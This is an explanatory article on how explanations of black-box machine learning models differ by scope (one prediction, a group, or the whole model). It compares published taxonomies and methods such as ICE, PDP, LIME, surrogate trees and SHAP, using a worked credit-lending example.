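# Levels of Granularity in Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Models

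## Black-box models and what an explanation can cover

Lenders, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, how to treat a patient and whom to release on bail. The people affected by these decisions often want reasons for them, and so do the people accountable for them. Researchers in explainable AI, also known as interpretable machine learning, try to provide those reasons. An explanation can cover a single decision, the decisions about a group of people, or the behaviour of the model as a whole. These are different levels of granularity, and a statement that is true at one level can be false at another.

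Mathematically, a trained model is a function. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as a map from a space of features to a space of predictions, where a feature is one recorded fact about a case. The learning algorithm is also a function, which takes past records and returns the model.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the probability f(x) that an applicant x will default, and refuses anyone above 25%. The features are income, existing debt, length of credit history, employment status and a few dozen others. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. The software adds up the 500 numbers and converts the sum into a probability. Tree ensembles like this are a realistic choice for tabular data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with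 Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, generally outperform deep neural networks on such data.

If each tree is six tests deep, it has up to 64 endings, and the whole model up to 32,000. An employee with the file and enough patience could recompute any applicant's score by hand, but nobody could tell from reading the file why the score was high. Large models are usually called black boxes because of this opacity, and publishing the lender's 500 trees would not remove it. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, as Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Based on its documentation, she thinks COMPAS would count as an interpretable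 model if its owner published it.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

The lender could have built a model that was easier to follow. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to present an explainable model of default risk, and supplied a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) responded with a model that works like a scorecard. An "external risk estimate" below 64 adds 1.799 points of risk, one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094, and similar tables cover the other features. The model turns the points into ten subscores and the subscores into a probability of default, so a reader can follow the whole calculation.

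This transparency did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured here by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter; guessing scores 0.5. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of the work, reports an AUC of 0.806 for the scorecard. With the same preprocessed features, a two-layer neural network and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, each scored 0.800.

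The alternative is to keep the black box and explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. Rudin thinks this is a mistake when the stakes are high. She argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. She also argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box on every input, because if it did, the explanation could replace the black box.

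Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, take the opposite view, though they do not regard the matter as settled. On their real datasets, the black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917, while an additive model, which fits a separate curve for each feature and sums the curves, averaged 0.900. They attribute the gap to effects that arise only when features combine. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* also describes additive models as competitive on tabular data but weaker where such combinations dominate. The accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model therefore depends on the data, and a lender can measure it by fitting both models. Training time can also differ. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, found that those that explicitly optimise for sparse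 models took significantly longer to train.

None of this helps an auditor who has to account for a model already running, or an applicant who can see only its outputs. They need an explanation made after the model has been built, and they have to decide what it should cover.

### Three questions about one model

Someone might ask any of these about the lender's model:

- Why did it refuse this applicant?
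- How does it treat self-employed applicants?
- What does it reward in general?

An answer to the opening question is a per-prediction explanation, which most authors call local and which has to hold for one input. An answer to the last question is a global explanation, which has to hold for every input the model might receive. An answer to the question about the self-employed is an intermediate explanation, which holds for more than one input but not all. The level, or scope, of an explanation is the set of inputs for which its author claims it holds.

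The FICO scorecard came with global, local and intermediate explanations. The points tables are global. For one applicant, "Demo 1", who had a predicted default risk of 95.2%, Chen and colleagues list the factors that weighed most, including recent delinquency and an average of 48 months or less on file. They also give a rule, covering 700 people, that the model predicts high risk whenever the external risk estimate is below 63 and the revolving debt burden is above 73. The software found this rule in response to a query about one person, Observation 6 in the dataset, but the explanation is intermediate because it covers 700 people and a single low-risk prediction among them would refute it.

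Readers go wrong when they apply an explanation beyond its scope. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses one person for having "too many accounts open" while the same model approves another with just as many. The reason may be a sound explanation of that one refusal, but it is false as a general rule about the model.

For the invented lender, an explanation of a single prediction might be a feature attribution, a set of numbers showing how much each feature contributed to the output. Suppose the average predicted risk over all applicants is 16%, and the refused applicant's is 42%. An attribution divides the 26-point difference among her features: 11 for heavy debt, 8 for a short credit history, 8 for self-employment, and minus 1 for a good income.

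Her credit history and her employment status do not act separately, however. Suppose that half of all applicants are self-employed, that half of each group have a short credit history, and that the average predictions are these:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8% | 12% |
| Self-employed | 12% | 32% |

A short history adds 4 points for a salaried applicant and 20 for a self-employed one. This is an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The average effect is 12 points, a figure that fits neither group. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a standard way of taking such a function apart, which splits each prediction into an overall average, a main effect for each feature, and a remainder that belongs to the combination. For self-employed applicants with short histories it gives

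32 = 16 + 6 + 6 + 4,

where the sixes are the main effects of the short history and of self-employment, and the 4 is the interaction.

How an attribution assigns the 4 points is a matter of convention. It can leave them out, which gives the short history 6, split them evenly, which gives the 8 in the refused applicant's list, or credit each feature with the whole interaction, which gives 10. Herbinger and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between explanation methods to this choice. The rest comes from how methods handle correlated features. All three figures describe the same applicant and the same model, so a difference between two attributions does not show that either is wrong.

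For the general question, one common answer is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the predictions of the black box. The lender might train a single tree with three or four tests on the decisions of its 500-tree model and show that to a regulator. Fidelity measures how closely the two agree:

fidelity = (inputs on which surrogate and black box agree) / (inputs checked).

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which measures how closely a surrogate imitates the black box, from accuracy, which compares predictions with actual outcomes. A surrogate can therefore imitate an inaccurate model perfectly. When the output is a probability rather than a yes or no, measuring fidelity requires a finer comparison. Selbæk and Hammer rebuild the predictions from the explanation alone, then compute how much of the variation in the black box's output these rebuilt predictions reproduce on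 cases that were not used to produce the explanation.

Rudin observes that a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about the black box 10% of the time. Which cases it gets wrong matters a good deal. Suppose the small tree and the black box agree on 900 of 1,000 applicants, and all 100 disagreements concern the 500 who are self-employed. Fidelity is then 80% for the self-employed and 100% for the other 500, who are salaried, but the regulator can't learn this from the 90% figure. Rudin also warns that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data she has worked with, so a surrogate for a model that predicts rearrest could rely on race and nearly always agree with the model, even if the model never used race.

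### What "granularity" can mean

Authors use "granularity", and the related terms "local" and "global", for three separate choices: how many inputs an explanation covers, how coarse its vocabulary is, and which part of the model it describes. The levels of explanation in the three questions to the lender differ only in the number of inputs covered. Many errors in classifying methods come from confusing that number with one of the other two choices.

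Vocabulary is the easiest to mistake, because research on it also uses the term "levels". In *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, Patil and Främling (2023) use a levels structure, a concept from game theory, to group features in a sequence of levels. At the bottom level, each feature is its own group. Each higher level merges some groups from the level below, and the top level has a single group, the grand coalition, containing every feature. The lender could merge income and debt into "finances" and credit history and late payments into "record", then merge those two groups.

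Patil and Främling group features to explain a model's prediction of whether one Titanic passenger, an eight-year-old boy travelling first class, survived the sinking. They combine the number of siblings and spouses aboard with the number of parents and children as FAMILY, and the fare with the cabin class as WEALTH. The importance of a feature or group is how far the prediction can move when those features vary and the others stay at the boy's values, as a share of the model's full range. Age has an importance of 0.642, FAMILY 0.498 and WEALTH 0.388. Grouping makes the explanation shorter and coarser, but it still covers only one passenger, so an intermediate coalition of features does not produce an explanation of intermediate scope.

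Coarser words also have a drawback. The two features inside FAMILY push the boy's prediction in opposite directions, so measuring the group's signed influence instead of its importance gives a value near zero. Patil and Främling call this potentially misleading, since a reader would conclude that family hardly mattered. Averaging over people can also hide opposite effects, but those effects belong to different people, while here both belong to the same boy.

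The remaining sense concerns which part of the model is explained. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) considers transparency for the entire model, for individual components such as parameters, and for the training algorithm. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates transparency of components with what other authors call global interpretability "on a modular level". The part of the model explained is separate from the set of applicants the explanation covers, since an account of what one of the lender's 500 trees does can hold for everyone who applies. Calderon and Reichart (2024) make a similar separation for language models in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, where they sort methods by the mechanism explained, the terms used, and the scope. They class mechanistic interpretability, the study of neurons and other internal components, as global, so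 they don't use "global" to mean "the whole model".

The three choices can vary independently, as some statements about the lender's model show:

| Statement | Inputs covered | Vocabulary | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your debt added 11 points." | One applicant | Single feature | Whole |
| "Your finances added 10 points." | One applicant | Group of features | Whole |
| "For the self-employed, a short credit history adds 20 points." | Self-employed applicants | Single feature | Whole |
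| "Tree 212 tests debt first." | All applicants | Single feature | One tree |

Several authors distinguish the scope of an explanation from its focus. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists the two as separate axes. Herbinger and colleagues decide on the scope, and on whether to explain single features or groups of features, before they compare methods, because they hold that the alternatives "describe fundamentally different aspects".

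*GIN-Graph* (2025) uses "local" and "global" to describe the size of an explanation, not how many predictions it covers. The paper explains neural networks that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, by generating an example graph typical of a class. It defines granularity as k = 1 − min(1, b/a), where b is the number of nodes in the example and a is the average number in the data. If molecules average 20 atoms, the three-atom group NO₂ scores 0.85. The paper calls such a small fragment a "local" explanation and a molecule-sized one "global", though it notes that both describe the model rather than any single prediction. Readers who rely on the labels could mistake the fragment for the same kind of explanation as the reasons for one applicant's refusal. It is safer to ask which inputs could supply a counterexample. Only the applicant's own case could contradict "your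 debt added 11 points", but any molecule in a class could contradict a fragment offered as typical of everything the model assigns to that class, however small the fragment is.

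## How published taxonomies define the levels

Nearly every taxonomy of explanation methods has a global category and a local one, but the definitions of both terms vary between taxonomies. Some taxonomies add a level in between. One early scheme, often reused in later work, sorts models by which part a person can understand, which has little to do with which inputs an explanation covers.

### The model, its parts and its training

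In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton complains that papers call models interpretable without defining the term. He proposes separate definitions for the whole model, its components and its training algorithm.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Someone with the inputs and the parameters should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. For a decision tree, Lipton notes, this could refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of the path that one case takes through it, and the size can grow much faster than the path. One of the lender's trees has up to 64 endings, but scoring an applicant takes only six tests. The full model has up to 32,000 endings and needs 3,000 tests per applicant, so it fails on either reading. Lipton applies the same standard to the kinds of model that people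 usually regard as simple, so a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. This disqualifies some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if their arithmetic is easy. Lipton also warns against trusting a weight just because it looks meaningful. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

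Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. In 2016, Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning.

None of these definitions refers to a set of inputs. Lipton uses "local" only when discussing post-hoc explanations. One of his examples is the saliency map, a picture of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, so the map applies only to that one image. His other example is a simple linear model that approximates the black box in a region near one point, which covers more than one input. Later definitions of "local" have the same ambiguity.

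Later authors have also changed Lipton's terms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this, because a person can add up three anonymous features by hand, which makes the model simulatable, but it isn't decomposable unless they know what the features stand for. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, algorithmic transparency means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open. The lender could meet that condition by publishing its 500 trees, but the trees would not show whether training converges.

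### Global and local as needs

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines global interpretability as knowing "what patterns are present in general", such as the key features governing galaxy formation. It defines local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) offer the distinction between global and local interpretability as a hypothesis about what people need from explanations. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well a method worked for a task. Statistical analysis of the table could then reveal which tasks have similar needs. Because filling it in would be expensive, they guess which factors might emerge and suggest testing them in cheaper experiments on simulated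 tasks. Besides global versus local, their guesses include how long the user has, how expert the user is, and which part of the problem has not been fully specified. They expect global interpretability to matter for science and for detecting bias, and local interpretability to matter for justifying a decision.

A year later, Guidotti and colleagues adopted scope, time and expertise as properties of a model's interpretability, but they defined "global" much more strictly. For them, a model is globally interpretable if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. A general pattern such as "the model penalises heavy debt" counts towards global interpretability for Doshi-Velez and Kim but falls far short of Guidotti and colleagues' definition.

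### Four formal problems

Guidotti and colleagues then define four problems that a method can solve. They write b for the black box, D for a dataset of records with their outcomes, f for the procedure that builds the explanation, and c for a comprehensible predictor, meaning a predictive model that people can understand. A function, ε, turns c into something readable.

| Problem | Formal statement | Example for the lender |
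|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | f(b, D) = c_g, and ε_g(c_g) = E | A small tree that imitates all 500 trees |
| Outcome explanation | f(b, D) = c_l, and ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e | A simple model that imitates the black box for one applicant, and the rule it applies to her |
| Inspection | f(b, D) = v | A chart of average predicted risk by length of credit history |
| Transparent design | L(D) = c | A scorecard that replaces the 500 trees |

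In model explanation, the procedure returns a global predictor c_g that imitates the black box, and ε_g derives a set of explanations E from it. In outcome explanation, the procedure returns a local predictor c_l, and ε_l derives from it one explanation e for one record x. Because x appears only in that last step, the formula does not specify how far from x the local predictor must imitate the black box, so c_l might imitate the black box well for one record or for thousands. A global decision tree could serve as c_l, with the branch that x follows as the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues give a path through a decision tree as an example of e.

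Inspection differs in that it returns a representation v, visual or textual, which need not be usable for prediction. On the averages given earlier for the lender, a chart of credit history would have two bars, 10% for long histories and 22% for short ones. The chart is accurate, but it doesn't show that the model gives self-employed applicants with short histories an average of 32%. An auditor can measure the fidelity of c_g or c_l by comparing its predictions with the model's, but to do the same for v she would first have to rebuild predictions from it.

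Inspection also has no fixed scope. Guidotti and colleagues define it as a way to understand how the black box works or why it returns some predictions more often than others. Their examples include partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature changes, but a curve for a single applicant would also represent the model's behaviour. Inspection therefore does not correspond to one level, so the four problems are not four levels. Transparent design does not correspond to one level either. It starts from the data without any black box, and the resulting model can be comprehensible globally or only locally.

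*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses the four problems to sort 312 papers that introduced explanation methods, but changes their definitions slightly. It defines model explanation as a global explanation by means of an interpretable predictive model, and inspection as a global explanation of "some specific property" of the model or its prediction. Because inspection now has a global scope, the single applicant's curve has no obvious place, since it shows one property but is not global. It fits best under outcome explanation, which now means explaining a prediction for a particular input and no longer requires a local predictor, so a plain list of feature contributions also qualifies.

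Nauta and colleagues write f for the black box and e for the explanation method, while Guidotti and colleagues write b for the black box. In Nauta and colleagues' notation, a local explanation is e(f(x)) and a global one is e(f). Neither expression represents an explanation for a group of inputs. Nauta and colleagues add that a set of outcome explanations can together form a global explanation for inspection, so the same calculations can be classed as local or global.

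*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence from its interpretation. Attention weights, which some neural networks compute for the parts of each input, are local evidence because they belong to one input and one prediction. Reading them as the importance of each part for that prediction is a local interpretation. Combining the weights from a whole dataset and looking for patterns is a global interpretation.

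### Molnar's five scopes, and what he kept

Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* puts parts of the model and sets of inputs in a single list. An early edition has a chapter called *Scope of Interpretability* with these entries:

- Algorithm transparency: how the algorithm learns a model, which someone can know without seeing the data or the trained model.
- Global, holistic interpretability: how the trained model makes its predictions, understood as a whole.
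- Global interpretability on a modular level: how parts of the model, such as one weight or one split in a tree, influence predictions.
- Local interpretability for a single prediction.
- Local interpretability for a group of predictions.

The levels for the algorithm, the whole model and its modules correspond to Lipton's definitions, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* explicitly equates the holistic level with simulatability. Only the levels for a single prediction and for a group of predictions specify which inputs an explanation covers.

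Molnar doubts that anyone achieves holistic understanding very often, since nobody can picture even a linear model with five features. He finds modules easier to grasp, but cautions that a weight makes sense only alongside the others. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms can have a negative weight if floor area is also included, because buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms when two homes are the same size. He is more hopeful about single predictions, because a complicated model may behave simply near one case. The price of a flat may not rise evenly with size across the whole market, but it might do so within 10 square metres of a 100-square-metre flat.

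By March 2025, Molnar had reorganised these levels in the third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Leanpub). The chapter *Methods Overview* still distinguishes between the whole model, its parts and its predictions, but only for models that are interpretable by design. It no longer treats the learning algorithm as a separate scope. It classes post-hoc methods that work on any model as local if they explain individual predictions, or global if they describe average behaviour across a dataset.

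In the early edition, Molnar listed explanations for a group of predictions as local, though he said that global methods could handle them. In the third edition, he calls global methods "group-wise" or "regional" when they are applied to subsets of the data. A citation of Molnar for the level of a group explanation should therefore name the edition.

### Regions and cohorts

Other authors gave the middle level a name, commonly "region" or "cohort". A region is a part of the input space defined by stated conditions, such as self-employed applicants with less than two years of credit history. A cohort is any group of cases explained together, whether or not a short rule describes it.

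Sokol and Flach's *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses three levels: local, cohort and global. The fact sheets have the same entries for every explanation method, so that designers can compare methods and regulators or certification bodies can check them. With a separate entry for cohorts, developers can say that a method covers groups without claiming that it covers the whole model.

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, a paper that also presents an algorithm for finding groups with unusual behaviour, prefers "regional". He counts an explanation as regional if it meets at least one of two criteria:

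- C1: an algorithm identifies a region where many of the points share a common behaviour in the model, and the explanation includes a succinct description of them.
- C2: the explanation describes the common behaviour.

Because either criterion is enough, the category is wide. Google's GridViz tool lets engineers choose slices of advertising data and compare how a model treats them. It meets C2 but fails C1 because people choose the slices. Rules that guarantee a prediction whenever certain conditions hold meet C1, though Britton finds them coarse because they give only a single predicted value for the region. The statement that a short credit history adds 20 points for the self-employed is regional under C2, and the FICO rule that covers 700 people is regional under C1.

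Britton also describes regional explanations as exceptions to a model's global behaviour, but under both criteria, a region where the model behaves exactly as it does everywhere else would still qualify. C1 does not require every point in the region to behave alike, so anyone who publishes a regional explanation should say how many points behave differently.

### Is there really a middle level?

The argument for making regional explanations a separate level is that they include information that global and local explanations leave out. Britton gives the example of a model that predicts daily bike-share rentals. "Warm weather increases ridership" is a fair global summary, but temperature may not matter on days of pouring rain. A local explanation might show that temperature added 60 riders on one particular day, but not which other days this applies to. He adds that nobody could realistically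 debug a model by explaining ten random records out of 100,000. A regional explanation identifies a boundary, such as the one between weekends and weekdays, and describes what changes there.

*Dimensions of Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, illustrates this with a model of bike rentals by hour. The average curve over all days hides the differences between them, and a plot with one curve per day is cluttered. Splitting the data into working and non-working days gives two clear patterns, with morning and evening peaks on working days and a late-morning peak on the rest. The slides identify finding such regions automatically as the challenge, which doesn't arise when explaining a single day or averaging over all of them. This argument is weaker for groups that a user has picked by hand, which Britton's definition also allows, because no boundaries have to be found.

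The middle level can also be seen as a stretch of a continuum between local and global. The LMU slides come close to this view by calling regional explanations a compromise between nuanced and high-level insights, though they still list three separate types. The best argument for the continuum is that a scope can contain any number of inputs, from one to all, and no particular number marks the end of "local". Published definitions support this. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, let a local interpretation cover one individual or "a small, specific region" of the prediction function. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) drops the word "small" and counts any subset of the input domain as local. By that definition, a statement about all self-employed applicants is local, even if they make up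 half of all applicants. Calderon and Reichart observe that accumulating local evidence can gradually reveal global tendencies, which also suggests that local and global differ in degree.

A continuum would need an order, however, and sets of inputs can't always be ordered by which contains which. Self-employed applicants and applicants under 30 overlap, but neither group contains the other, so neither group's explanation can be called more local. Ranking groups by size would produce an order, but it would ignore what makes a region useful. A rule that covers 700 people with similar predictions is more useful than a summary of 700 people picked at random.

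The remaining view classifies explanations of subgroups as either global or local. Stiglic and colleagues report that some authors recognise "cohort-specific" interpretability for subgroups of a population, but respond, citing Molnar, that the existing categories can cover it. An explanation of a subgroup is global if the analyst treats the subgroup as a population, and local if she collects explanations of its individual members. This view has the advantage of requiring no new methods, since an analyst can produce group explanations with software she already has.

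The two routes can give different answers, though. Suppose an analyst treats the lender's self-employed applicants as a complete dataset. Their average prediction is 22%. A short credit history adds 10 points to that, a long one subtracts 10, and employment status contributes nothing because everyone in the dataset shares it. Another analyst explains each of the same applicants by comparison with all applicants, whose average is 16%, and splits interactions evenly:

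| Self-employed applicants with | Start | Credit history | Self-employment | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short history | 16% | +8 | +8 | 32% |
| A long history | 16% | −8 | +4 | 12% |

The gap between a short and a long history is now 16 points instead of 20, and self-employment now appears as a reason. Both analysts calculated correctly, but they used different baselines. *Methods Overview* notes that changing the reference dataset changes the question that an attribution answers. If the second analyst compared each applicant only with other self-employed people, she would get the first analyst's figures. Calling a group explanation "really global" or "really local" therefore doesn't tell a reader which baseline it uses.

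Stiglic and colleagues list MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations) as both global and local, and concede that some recent approaches do not fit neatly into their groups. MUSE produces if-then rules that describe a whole model, along with separate rules for a part of the input space that the user cares about. In one application to a neural network trained on depression diagnoses, this subspace was built around exercise and smoking because patients can change those.

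Much of this disagreement comes from classifying different things. Molnar classifies calculations, as do Stiglic and colleagues, and a group explanation can use the same calculations as a global or a local one. Britton classifies what an explanation covers. Coverage matters more when judging whether an explanation answers the question asked, and the middle level is a separate category by that measure, though a very broad one.

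### Standards and current usage

The international standards bodies have kept to two levels. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, was published in September 2025. The March 2025 draft defines a global explanation as one that describes how model predictions "are determined", and a local explanation as one that describes how a single prediction "was determined". It defines no term for a group-level explanation. The published edition likewise divides its treatment of post-hoc methods into parts headed "Local" and "Global".

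The omission is a little odd, because the draft defines a system's behaviour more broadly than it defines scope. Behaviour includes a particular decision, "a relationship among multiple decisions", and a statistical property of the complete set of decisions. An explanation of how the lender treats the self-employed concerns the second of these, but the draft has no name for that explanation's scope.

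A note in the draft adds that a global explanation gives an overall understanding of the model's "typical operation", which is a weaker requirement than in some academic definitions. Suppose that a higher income lowers predicted risk for nearly all of the lender's applicants but raises it for a few hundred. The statement "higher income lowers risk" describes the model's typical operation. It also describes the model's average behaviour across a dataset, which is how Molnar's third edition defines the role of a global method. It does not meet the definition from Guidotti and colleagues, which requires a global explanation to account for every possible outcome. Calderon and Reichart define global explanations over the entire data distribution, which excludes combinations of features that no real applicant would have, whereas Stiglic and colleagues include those combinations by referring to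 all possible inputs. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the word "global" alone whether the lender's statement allows exceptions.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on software requirements, also uses two levels. It includes a requirement that a system should be able to adapt the scope of its explanations by providing local or global information. A lender's software could meet this requirement by explaining single refusals and the model as a whole, yet still be unable to explain how the model treats self-employed applicants.

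## Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model

Most common methods for explaining one prediction have a global counterpart. The two kinds of method are easiest to compare on a simplified version of the lender's model that uses only credit history and employment status. Its predictions are the four averages given earlier: 32% for self-employed applicants with short histories, 8% for salaried applicants with long ones, and 12% for each of the other two groups. Each group is a quarter of all applicants, and the overall average is still 16%. With a limit of 25%, the lender refuses only self-employed applicants with short histories.

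### ICE curves and partial dependence plots

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows what the model would predict for one case if one of its features took other values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. The analyst picks a feature j and a case i, lists values z across the feature's range, and puts each of them into the case's record while leaving the other features alone. The height of the curve at z is the prediction for the altered record:

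ICEᵢ(z) = f(z, xᵢ,₋ⱼ),

where xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for the other features of case i. With only two possible credit histories, the lender's curves have two points each. For a self-employed applicant, they are 12% for a long history and 32% for a short one. For a salaried applicant, they are 8% and 12%.

The partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average of these curves over n cases:

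PDP(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ ICEᵢ(z).

For the lender, it gives the 10% and 22% shown in the earlier bar chart. The calculation is the same as before until the last step, where averaging the curves discards which curve belonged to which applicant. Curves that run in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, draw both kinds of curve for a model that estimates footballers' market values. The model values Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros. When they changed only his age, the highest estimate was more than three times the lowest. In the PDP for all players, age reduced the estimated value about fivefold. Neither figure can replace the other. Ronaldo's also needs caution because most players in the data were younger than he was, so the model may be poorly fitted around him.

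ICE curves and PDPs both become unreliable when features are correlated. Either method will give a 20-year-old applicant a 25-year credit history, and the model will return a prediction for this impossible person. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which two features were never positive together, then trained a random forest, a model that averages many trees. Its ICE curves rose steadily through the region where there were no data. In a model of wine quality, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased and then rose, but the data contained no such wines in the range where it rose. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each curve at the case's actual value, so that readers can see how far the rest of the curve extends beyond the data. This works for a handful of curves, but Britton notes that with many cases the lines overlap and hide the interesting ones.

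Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of the impossible combinations. The analyst divides the feature's range into K narrow intervals. In each interval she takes only the cases whose own value falls there, moves them from the lower edge to the upper edge, and averages the changes in prediction. She then adds up the averages from left to right:

ALE(z) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ,₋ⱼ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)],

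where k runs over the intervals up to z, i runs over the nₖ cases in interval k, and zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are its edges. No applicant's history changes by more than the width of an interval. The price is that every interval needs enough cases to give a stable average.

A pattern in the curves may reflect only the model and not the world. If a feature does not interact with the others, its ICE curves are parallel, so curves with different slopes show that the model contains interactions. But a flexible model can fit interactions to noise. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues simulate data in which the feature has no interactions, refit the model 19 times, and hide the real plot among the 19 results. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, that is evidence of an interaction in the data at the 5% significance level. The real plot was easy to identify for the choice between therapy and medication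 in a depression trial, but the evidence was only modest for pH in the wine model.

### LIME and surrogate trees

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. To explain a case x, the software generates many variations of it and runs the black box on each. It gives every variation z a weight that shrinks with its distance d from x. It then fits a linear model g, usually limited to a few features, by minimising

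Σ w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², where w(z) = exp(−d(x, z)² / σ²).

The coefficients of g are the explanation. The width σ controls how quickly the weights fall, and the user has to choose it or accept the software's default.

This choice matters a good deal. For a refused applicant in the small lending model, there are only four possible records. Suppose that her own has a weight of 1, and that each changed feature multiplies the weight by some fixed factor. The fitted linear model then depends on the factor as follows:

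| Weight factor for each changed feature | Points added by a short history | Linear model's prediction for her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all records count equally) | 12.0 | 28.0% |
| 1/2 | 14.7 | 30.2% |
| 1/10 | 18.5 | 31.9% |

The applicant's actual prediction is 32%, and lengthening her history would lower it by 20 points. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the LIME coefficient approaches 20. When all records count equally, the coefficient is 12, the average effect over all applicants, and the "local" model is a linear surrogate for the whole black box. The scope of a LIME explanation therefore depends on the neighbourhood width set in the software, and a coefficient means little unless its author also reports that width.

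LIME relies on random variations of a record, and few of them carry much weight when the neighbourhood is narrow. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, warn that explanations from methods of this kind vary with the sample. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) describe a related check in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*. The check divides the difference between the explanations for two similar records by the distance between the records, and takes the largest such ratio in the neighbourhood. A large ratio means that nearly identical applicants receive very different reasons.

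A surrogate tree applies the same idea to the whole model. Over a set of inputs, the analyst looks for the tree T, among those with no more than a chosen number of endings, that minimises

Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − T(xᵢ)]².

This is LIME's objective without the weights, so it doesn't centre on any one case. She then checks the tree's fidelity on other inputs. TREPAN, a 1996 method that Bodria and colleagues list as global, extracts such a tree from a neural network. SP-LIME, an extension of LIME, instead builds a global explanation by selecting a varied set of local explanations to represent the model.

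For the lender, a tree with a single test on employment status predicts 10% for salaried applicants and 22% for the self-employed. It reproduces 41% of the variation in the black box's predictions. Adding a second test, on the credit history of the self-employed, raises this to 98%. The tree now predicts 10%, 12% or 32%, and it makes the right decision about every applicant.

The one-test tree misleads in the way surrogates usually do. It leaves out credit history, although the model relies on it exactly as much as on employment status. A tree that tested credit history instead would have the same fidelity, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which feature appears. When features are correlated, the choice can also change from one sample to the next. A regulator should therefore never treat a feature's absence from a small surrogate as evidence that the model doesn't use it.

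### SHAP values, permutation importance and SAGE

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, produces feature attributions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. The method needs a value v(S) for every set of features S, namely the prediction when only the features in S are known and the rest are averaged out. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

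φⱼ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|),

where S runs over all sets of the other features and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In words, it is the average change from revealing feature j, taken over every order in which one could reveal the features.

For a refused applicant, the prediction is 16% when nothing is known about her, 22% when either her short history or her employment status is known, and 32% when both are known. Revealing her short history adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 8 points. Employment status also has a SHAP value of 8, and the two values add up to the 16 points by which her prediction exceeds the average prediction.

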